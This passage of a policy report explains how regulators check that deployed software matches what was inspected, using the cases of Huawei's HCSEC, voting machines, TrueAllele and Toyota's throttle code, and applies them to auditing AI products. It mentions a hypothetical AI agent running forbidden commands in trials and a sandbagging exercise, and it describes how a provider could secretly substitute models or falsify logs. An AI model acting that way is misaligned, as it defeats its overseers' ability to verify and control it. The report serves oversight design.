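If the maker builds its product from code other than what the inspectors examined, their findings may not apply to the product. This can happen without dishonesty. ES&S, for example, blamed a typographical error after California officials said the stored copy of its voting software differed from the code they had approved.

Having the right source code is not enough either, because customers run a binary. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb, 2021) points out that almost all software now reaches users pre-built. Someone who tampers with the build process can add code to the binary that does not appear in the source.

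### Hashes and reproducible builds

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. The common SHA-256 method always produces 64 characters, and the smallest change to the file produces a completely different string. GIGAcalculator's *SHA-256 Generator* gives an example in which one letter differs:

| Text | Start of the hash |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb307d78094 |
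| The quick brown fox jumps over tha lazy dog | 77125ec2f977a62a |

If two files have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical. A company can also give out the hash of a secret program without revealing the program.

Suppose an inspector has approved the bank's loan-screening code, which rejects incomes below 20,000, and builds a binary from it. The rule becomes the bytes 3D 20 4E 00 00. If the binary on the bank's server has 3D 08 52 00 00 instead, its threshold is 21,000, and the hashes of the two binaries will differ. But the hashes will also differ if the build tool writes the time into each binary and the inspector built one at 10:01 and the bank the other at 10:02. The inspector cannot tell from the hashes whether someone changed the rule or only the time is different.

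A reproducible build removes this problem. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions can create a bit-for-bit identical copy. Someone independent still has to rebuild the program. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that very few people do, although the code behind the Chromium browser and many other programs would allow it.

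### Huawei's equipment in British networks

Britain spent a decade trying to match source code to equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the government. Huawei owned the centre, but GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, vetted its staff. According to Verdict, the minister Oliver Dowden said the centre was part of Huawei in order to protect the company's intellectual property.

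The staff could read the source code of Huawei products used in Britain, but they failed when they first tried to match it to the equipment in 2011. Huawei's head office had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought, and nobody could rebuild the whole product from part of its code. In December 2016 the company promised to supply all the code and the means to build it. It sent everything again in 2017, and every new package contained more code than before.

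The complete code still did not produce matching binaries. Huawei and the centre then ran a joint trial on four products. By early 2018 they could reliably rebuild one, according to that year's report by the HCSEC Oversight Board, which included officials, network operators and a Huawei executive. No British operator could install the version they could rebuild at the time, because it depended on other software versions that the operators' networks did not have.

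The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) traced the trouble to how Huawei built its software:

- The computers used for building still held files from earlier builds.
- Some tools could produce different binaries from the same code.
- Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly.
- The centre could not easily recreate many of the conditions in which Huawei had built its products.

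The centre had described many of these faults in 2016, and Huawei had rejected its findings. The centre would accept small differences between binaries if Huawei could explain them, so the test was not especially strict.

The board concluded that it could give only "limited assurance" about the equipment, partly because nobody could be confident that the networks were running the reviewed code. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that oversaw the work, blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

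Reviewing code that hadn't been matched to the version in use was still worthwhile. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to operators. A serious flaw in one version is a good reason to suspect the next, and some flaws persisted in newer versions. But a review that finds no flaws in the wrong version gives much less assurance about the version in use.

The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that the centre had matched eight builds, but Huawei had done this as a special project for Britain, not as part of its normal process. Britain's four operators were also running five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei promised matching builds of everything it sold to British networks from December 2020.

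The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* described the matching as on track but found no overall improvement in the quality of the software. Matching can show which code a network is running, but that code may still be of poor quality.

Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) says the decision followed NCSC advice that US sanctions on Huawei's supply chain had made the security of its products impossible to manage. The public cannot easily find out whether Huawei kept its promise about matching builds. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that no annual report had appeared since 2021. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reported that the government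 has ended the oversight board's work.

### Voting machines and slot machines

American election officials avoid Huawei's problem by having the inspector produce the binary. The Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency that certifies voting systems, calls this a trusted build. Texas Secretary of State's *Mastering Hash Validation* describes how the resulting hashes reach the counties. The whole process is:

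1. An approved laboratory builds the software from the source code it has examined.
2. It installs the software on a voting machine, tests it, and records a hash of each file.
3. The commission passes these trusted hashes to the state, which passes them to its counties.
4. County officials compute hashes of the software on their own machines and compare them with the trusted ones.

It matters who checks the installed software. Zero Day's *Voting's Hash Problem* quotes an email in which Texas officials objected to ES&S technicians checking software that they had installed themselves. The officials wrote that one purpose of the check was "to keep the vendor honest". Princeton CITP's *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing* found an obstacle to independent checks in ES&S's sales contract, which voids the warranty if anyone other than ES&S does the acceptance testing.

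A machine running malicious software could display the trusted hash, much as the researchers' firmware for Sequoia's machines counted correctly during tests. Federal rules therefore say that officials should be able to check a voting system's software without using software on that system. According to Princeton CITP, ES&S's checking tool did not meet this requirement.

A newer method uses a security chip. In VotingWorks' *Signed Hash Validation*, the machine uses a key in the chip to sign its system hash and the current time, and displays the result as a QR code. An official scans the code, and a website checks the signature. This is quick, but VotingWorks makes the machine, issues its certificate, and runs the website, so officials who want to check the maker independently would need another method.

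Nevada's gambling regulators use a similar approach for slot machines. They approve each model, and an inspector can compare the program in a casino's machine with the approved one. Under *NRS 463.305* (2020) of the Nevada Revised Statutes, the regulators keep a list of approved devices, and anyone who operates an unapproved device, or one with an unapproved significant modification, faces disciplinary action. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026) cites a power to inspect every gaming device in the state. A casino that replaces an approved program with an unapproved one therefore breaks the law even if the new program is fair, so the inspector does not have to prove that it cheats.

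### A DNA program newer than its studies

Validation studies can also be out of date. Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and justice, noted in a brief in the Pickett case that the version of TrueAllele used on the DNA evidence was newer than every validation study cited in Cybergenetics' report and in the prosecution's first brief. None of the peer-reviewed studies in the prosecution's appendix appeared to use the same version of the component that calculates the match statistic as the one used in the case.

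This does not show that the new version was wrong. Most updates probably leave the results alone, and the older studies are still evidence that the method works. But those studies cannot detect a mistake introduced later, as New York's experience with FST showed.

The maker can close most of this gap without repeating every study, by running the new version on the old studies' samples and explaining any result that changed by more than the program's normal variation. If 98 of 100 likelihood ratios stayed the same and two rose tenfold, an inspector could search the change log for changes that might explain those two. This check might still miss a fault that affects only unusual mixtures.

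### What a hash leaves out of an AI product

A hash reliably identifies a model's weights because changing a single weight changes the hash. Hashing a one-terabyte model at one gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes. Inspectors should record the hash when they begin and keep it with their findings.

For AI models, inspecting the finished weights and checking that the product uses them is much more practical than rebuilding the weights from the training code and data. Rebuilding could cost as much as the original training, and tiny differences in how the chips round numbers could still lead to different weights.

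Even then, identical weights do not guarantee identical behaviour, because an AI company can change several other things:

- **Compression:** the company may store each weight less precisely to save money. The tiny loan model in the first section multiplies income in thousands by 0.4 and subtracts 8, so its threshold is 20,000. If compression rounds 0.4 to 0.5, the threshold falls to 16,000. Real compression is usually much gentler, but it can still change borderline answers.
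- **System prompt, filters and tools:** for example, a model that could only write emails may gain the ability to send them.
- **Routing:** the product may send some requests to a different model, perhaps a cheaper one that nobody has inspected.

The inspectors can also hash the compressed weights, the prompt, the filters, the tool software and the routing rules. They cannot do the same for a web search, because its results keep changing. Even if the files on one server match, that does not prove that the company sent a particular customer's request to that server.

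### Finding out which model answered

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the problem a customer faces. A provider could intentionally or accidentally substitute a smaller, compressed or fine-tuned model, or one from another family, and the customer sees only text. A good test has to detect these substitutions without flagging honest providers.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tests for model substitution using only the text of a service's answers. Honest providers run the same model with different settings, including the temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, so the test looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model at any temperature. The researchers collected 143,955 responses from 26 honest services, each offering one of two openly published models, and from seven services that supplied six substitute models. The false-alarm rate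 was at most 6.9% on every honest service. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations they tried.

The test is accurate enough to justify questioning a provider, but not punishing it. If a regulator tested 100 honest services at the highest of those error rates, it would wrongly flag about seven. Repeating the test might not help, because an honest provider with unusual settings could fail every time. The test also requires knowing how likely the advertised model was to write each answer, which outsiders can calculate for a published model but usually not for a secret one.

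*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that methods based only on a model's output or style are often not robust against realistic substitution. Its method examines the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services display, so it doesn't work on services that hide them.

An inspector with access to the company's systems can test whether the inspected version is in use by rerunning a random sample of logged requests on it and comparing the outputs. If 5% of requests went to another model, a sample of 100 would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% did, the chance would be 63%. The logs must include the exact settings for each request, and the inspector has to allow for small differences in output between chips. A dishonest company could falsify its logs, so the inspector should compare some of them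 with what customers received.

Protected hardware could provide stronger proof if it also signed each answer, so customers could check which approved version produced it. The company would have to run the whole service on such hardware, including the filters and routing, which would be expensive.

### Which updates need a new inspection

AI companies update their products so often that a full inspection each time would be impossible. The Nevada Gaming Commission's draft *Regulation 14* (2022) offers a useful model. It defined a modification as a change that affects how a device plays, including a change to its control program, but excluded replacing one component with another that the state had already approved.

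For an AI product, the rules might look like this:

| Update | What the inspectors should do |
|---|---|
| Moving the same files to similar computers | Check the hashes |
| Compressing the weights further | Repeat the main tests, especially any with borderline results |
| Rewording the system prompt or adjusting a filter | Repeat the tests that it could affect |
| Adding a tool that can act on other systems | Inspect the product again with the tool |
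| Training the model further, or replacing it | Carry out a new inspection |
| Sending requests to another model | Inspect that model too, unless it has already passed for the same use |

Inspectors should use the repeated tests to judge whether an update is minor. If the inspected agent ran a forbidden command in 2 of 500 trials and the updated one does so in 15 of 500, they should investigate further, even if the developer changed only one sentence of the prompt. A developer's description can also make large changes look small. Huawei described its 5G base station versions as a single product line, but the patches between them were extremely large.

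Inspectors should compare each update with the version they last inspected in full. If they compared it only with the previous update, ten small changes could each pass and together produce a very different product.

Developers could reasonably object that waiting for approval would delay urgent repairs. If someone finds a prompt that makes an agent break into other systems, developers should be able to block it the same day, as long as they keep the old version, promptly report the change and the new hashes, and let the inspectors test the repair afterwards.

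## Staffing and paying for inspections

A regulator with the legal power to inspect software still needs people who can understand it. When the CFTC proposed inspecting trading code, several commenters said that its staff would find the code unintelligible or that the agency lacked the resources to understand it.

Trading firms don't rely on the code alone either. At the 2016 roundtable, a representative of the trading firm KCG said the firm would start with its log files and might then ask a developer to explain the code. A regulator could do the same if it had the power to question developers and employed people who could tell when an answer was wrong.

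The other cases partly support the objection. The agencies' own staff lacked the skill to find the faults in New York's DNA program, California's voting machines and Volkswagen's firmware, but outside specialists found them.

### How long a review takes

Mark Perlin's estimate for TrueAllele, the DNA program in the Pickett case, makes the work sound hopeless. He said that a few dozen lines of its dense mathematical code could take hours to decipher, according to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division. At ten lines an hour, the calculation is:

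170,000 lines ÷ 10 lines an hour = 17,000 hours

17,000 hours ÷ 2,000 working hours a year = 8.5 years

Four people would need more than two years to review the code. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that reviewers study every line with equal care and have no tools.

In 2010 NASA reviewed the engine software of the 2005 Toyota Camry for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The software had more than 280,000 lines, which would take 14 years to read at Perlin's rate. NASA's software study lasted four months.

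NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) lists 33 specialists, nine of them with job titles in software or computing. If all nine had worked 11-hour days for 17 weeks, they would have spent about 8,400 hours on the review, less than a third of the 28,000 hours that Perlin's rate implies.

The team saved time by using static analysers, programs that search code for suspicious patterns without running it. One check produced 142 warnings, including one about a number too large for the variable meant to hold it. Engineers could examine those places instead of reading all the code. The team used several analysers because they found largely different problems.

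The engineers also focused on the parts most likely to open the throttle by mistake, such as those that read the accelerator pedal's position. They built simplified models of these parts and used a program to check every sequence of events in them. This method can reveal rare sequences that ordinary testing misses, but only if the model matches the real software.

The tools still needed experts. One was supposed to calculate the longest time a function could take, but it could not analyse any function in the team's sample without help. AI models can now do much of the first reading, but someone still has to confirm what they find. Inspectors of an AI company should not rely on that company's own model for this.

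### Why the road-safety agency called in NASA

Toyota had recalled more than seven million vehicles in four months because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal could stick. Some drivers and experts suspected an electronic fault as well. Congressional committees held seven hearings in early 2010, and some witnesses doubted that NHTSA had the expertise to find an electronic fault.

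NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) says the agency turned to NASA for its experience with electronics, software and complex systems. NHTSA's earlier investigations had found no defect in the electronic throttle, so its reputation was also at stake. Bringing in another agency helped with both expertise and credibility, though NHTSA still commissioned the work and reimbursed NASA for at least part of its cost.

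Toyota supplied the rooms and computers, and NASA agreed not to take away source code or design documents. The code's comments were in Japanese, so NASA's team needed interpreters and translation software. The team held four scheduled meetings a day with Toyota's engineers and sent them more than 100 requests for information. The engineers' colleagues in Japan worked on the answers overnight, U.S. time. Toyota also flew in specialists, most of whom stayed for a week or two, according to NASA's appendix on the software. A developer's staff time can therefore be a large part of an inspection's cost, even if it never appears in the regulator's budget.

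NASA examined the electronics as well as the code. It tested six cars from owners who had complained and exposed them to strong electromagnetic interference. In one accelerator pedal, a whisker of tin had grown between two contacts and caused a partial short circuit. In theory, this fault and a second, very specific one could together have opened the throttle, but NASA found no evidence that this was happening on the road.

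The team found no electronic or software fault that explained the reports of cars accelerating hard. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced the result and quoted NASA engineer Michael Kirsch as saying there was no evidence that electronics had caused large unintended accelerations. The report was more cautious, adding that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur".

The team left some work unfinished. It began building a version of the full program for automated testing only in mid-July, a month before the study ended, and it did not analyse all of the recursion. Recursion, in which a function calls itself directly or through other functions, can use up the memory set aside for temporary data.

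### A second review for the other side

Lawyers suing Toyota later hired Michael Barr, an engineer who specialises in software built into devices. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr (2013) wrote that he had led a team of seven in a secure room in Maryland since January 2012. They spent about 18 months examining the code, covered more vehicles than NASA had, and produced a report of over 800 pages. If all seven had worked full time, the review would have taken 10.5 person-years.

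Barr concluded that the software had defects that could cause unintended acceleration. The Camry's main processor ran 24 programs, called tasks. One of them, known in court as "Task X", calculated how far to open the throttle and also contained most of the protections against a fault. If a memory error stopped Task X, those protections stopped too, and the throttle could stay open. In a test shown to the jury, a car set to cruise at 68 mph accelerated past 90 mph after the task stopped.

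Barr, in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, his slides for the trial, also listed things that NASA had not known:

- **Temporary memory:** Toyota told NASA that the software used at most 41% of the 4,096 bytes available. Barr calculated 94%, before counting recursion, which would leave only about 250 bytes to spare.
- **Error correction:** NASA understood that the main processor's memory could detect and correct errors. Barr found that it could not.
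- **The monitoring chip:** a second chip checked the main processor, but NASA did not receive its source code. A Toyota witness testified that even Toyota did not receive it from the supplier.

In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota responsible for a 2007 crash that injured the driver and killed her passenger. It awarded $1.5 million for each victim, and Toyota settled before the jury could decide on additional damages.

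### What the two reviews settled

The reviews reached different conclusions partly because they answered different questions. NASA was looking for a fault that could explain complaints from across the country. Barr had to persuade a jury that a software fault was more likely than not to have caused one crash. A jury could therefore accept Barr's case even if NASA was right to say it had found no cause.

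Barr's review shows that NASA's negative result was weaker than the government's announcement suggested. With more time and access to more of the code, Barr found a way for the software to fail that NASA had not found. NASA was already concerned about recursion and knew that Toyota's tool for estimating memory use could not account for it. With a few more months and the monitoring chip's code, NASA might have found some of the same problems.

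The verdict does not show that software caused most of the reported accelerations. Barr's tests showed what a car did after Task X stopped, but they did not measure how often that happened on the road. He admitted he could not identify the exact defect in the Oklahoma case with certainty, because restarting the car removed the evidence.

NHTSA had good evidence of other causes. When it inspected cars after reported incidents in 2010, their data recorders indicated that drivers had pressed the accelerator and not the brake, or had braked only at the last moment. The one exception was a case in which the pedal was trapped. Of the 75 fatal incidents in complaints about Toyotas accelerating, 22 involved cars without an electronic throttle.

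Both teams also worked for someone with a stake in what they found. Barr's clients wanted damages, and NHTSA had already investigated the throttle without finding a defect. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely hard for independent experts to find out how the two agencies reached their conclusions. In April 2011, two months after publishing its report, NHTSA released some of the material it had withheld.

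An inspection team should list the facts it has accepted from the maker and check the ones its conclusion depends on. For an AI model, these might include whether the safety filters were on during a test and whether the logs record every tool the model used. The team will need engineers who can check such claims themselves.

### Four ways to obtain expertise

| Source | Main cost | Main conflict of interest | Partial remedy |
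|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | Salaries all year, in competition with industry | Defending the agency's past decisions, or hoping for a job with a developer | Outside review of sensitive cases, and a waiting period before joining a developer |
| Another agency | Reimbursement, and delays to that agency's own work | Pressure to support a fellow agency | Let it publish its own findings |
| Contracted academics | Fees, and limited time away from teaching and research | Grants or consulting work from developers | Public disclosure, and exclusion of people with close ties |
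| Auditors that the developer pays | Little public money, but the regulator has to check the work | Wanting the developer to hire them again | Let the regulator choose the auditor and fix the fee |

Permanent staff are worth the expense when inspections are frequent. Suppose a permanent engineer costs a regulator $300,000 a year, including overheads, and each inspection takes 40 days of an engineer's time. A contractor charging $2,000 a day would cost $80,000 per inspection, which is much cheaper if there is only one inspection a year. With four, the permanent engineer costs $75,000 per inspection, slightly less than the contractor. The permanent engineer also remembers what the last developer claimed, which a new contractor would have to learn.

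Even a regulator that contracts out most of its inspections needs a few technical staff to write sensible requests, choose good contractors and notice weak reports. NHTSA seems to have reached a similar conclusion, because after the Toyota inquiry it planned to hire more specialists in vehicle electronics as its needs and funding allowed.

Another agency can supply a whole team quickly, as NASA did when its software engineers started within a week of the initial proposal. But a borrowed team has to return to its own work, so the agreement should allow for an extension if an important question is still unanswered.

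Academics did most of the work in California's voting-machine review. They are a good choice for finding new kinds of fault, and their careers depend less on pleasing a regulator or a manufacturer. They may want to publish what they find, so the contract should specify what they can publish and when.

Auditors working for the maker can add useful evidence. Toyota hired the consulting firm Exponent, which analysed Toyota's code with a different tool from those NASA used. But a company can choose a firm it expects to be sympathetic, and the firm knows that the company will decide whether to hire it again. Britain's Huawei centre tried to limit a similar conflict of interest by having a government agency vet staff who worked for Huawei.

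The developer could pay a fixed fee to the regulator, which would then hire the inspectors and pay them the same amount whatever they found. This seems the best arrangement for routine inspections, since the public would not have to subsidise them and the developer could not reward a favourable report.

### AI oversight bodies and private auditors

The main public bodies for examining AI models started with very different resources. Britain committed an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In 2024 the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The European Commission announced the same year that its AI Office would have more than 140 staff, but that total included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technologists, so it is a poor measure of how many people can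 test a model. All these starting figures are a poor guide to what the bodies can do in 2026.

The British institute has already helped run demanding technical work, such as the 2025 sandbagging exercise. The AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three, but using them would take engineers who can run and retrain a very large model. It does not have to employ them all, because Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts must be independent of AI developers, a requirement that could be difficult to apply because many of the people who know these models best have worked for or been funded by a developer, or own shares in one.

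Private auditing of AI models is still developing, and METR's investigation at OpenAI showed how much control a developer can keep over an audit. Illinois's audit requirement should create steady demand for auditors from 2028, but it won't make them independent. A law could bar auditors from selling other services to the developer, make them disclose financial ties, and require developers to change auditors every few years. It should also require auditors to send the regulator the same report they give the developer.

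### A staffing plan for one inspection

This plan is for the ten-week inspection, described earlier, of an AI agent that can operate customers' computers. It assumes that the developer has delivered everything before the inspection starts and that its engineers answer questions daily.

| Role | People | Weeks each | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead inspector | 1 | 10 | Regulator |
| Engineers who test and fine-tune the model | 2 | 8 | One from the regulator, one from a university |
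| Security specialists who attack the product | 2 | 6 | Another agency |
| Engineer who maintains the computers and logs | 1 | 6 | Regulator |
| Lawyer who handles confidentiality and the developer's reply | 1 | 4 | Regulator |
| Specialist in the customers' work, such as hospital networks | 1 | 3 | Contractor |
| Statistician | 1 | 3 | University |
| Outsiders who repeat the most serious findings | 2 | 1 | Audit firm chosen by the regulator |

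The 11 people would work a total of 56 person-weeks, or 2,240 hours at 40 hours a week. That is about 16 times what METR's three researchers had at OpenAI, assuming eight-hour days. If a person-week costs $6,000 and the team uses 64 chips around the clock for five weeks at $3 an hour each, the budget is:

staff = 56 × $6,000 = $336,000

computing = 64 chips × 35 days × 24 hours × $3 = $161,280

reserve = 20% of the total so far = $99,456

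total = $596,736, or about $600,000

These prices are assumptions, and they exclude the cost of the developer's own staff. Specialists who could earn twice as much at an AI company might not work for $6,000 a week. At $12,000 a week, the total would rise to about $1 million. A narrower question would need fewer people. To find out whether one update caused an incident, for example, the regulator might not need the two attackers.

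The regulator's own staff would account for 28 of the 56 person-weeks. Five inspections a year would take 140 weeks of their time, or the work of about three full-time employees if each works 46 weeks a year. But the regulator would need at least four people, because a lawyer cannot replace an engineer, and more if inspections overlapped.

The reserve is for questions that are still open when the main tests end. At $6,000 a week per engineer, it would pay for about 16 more person-weeks, enough for two engineers to continue for two months. They might use the time to check a claim the developer made about its logs, or to obtain a supplier's component that the original request missed.
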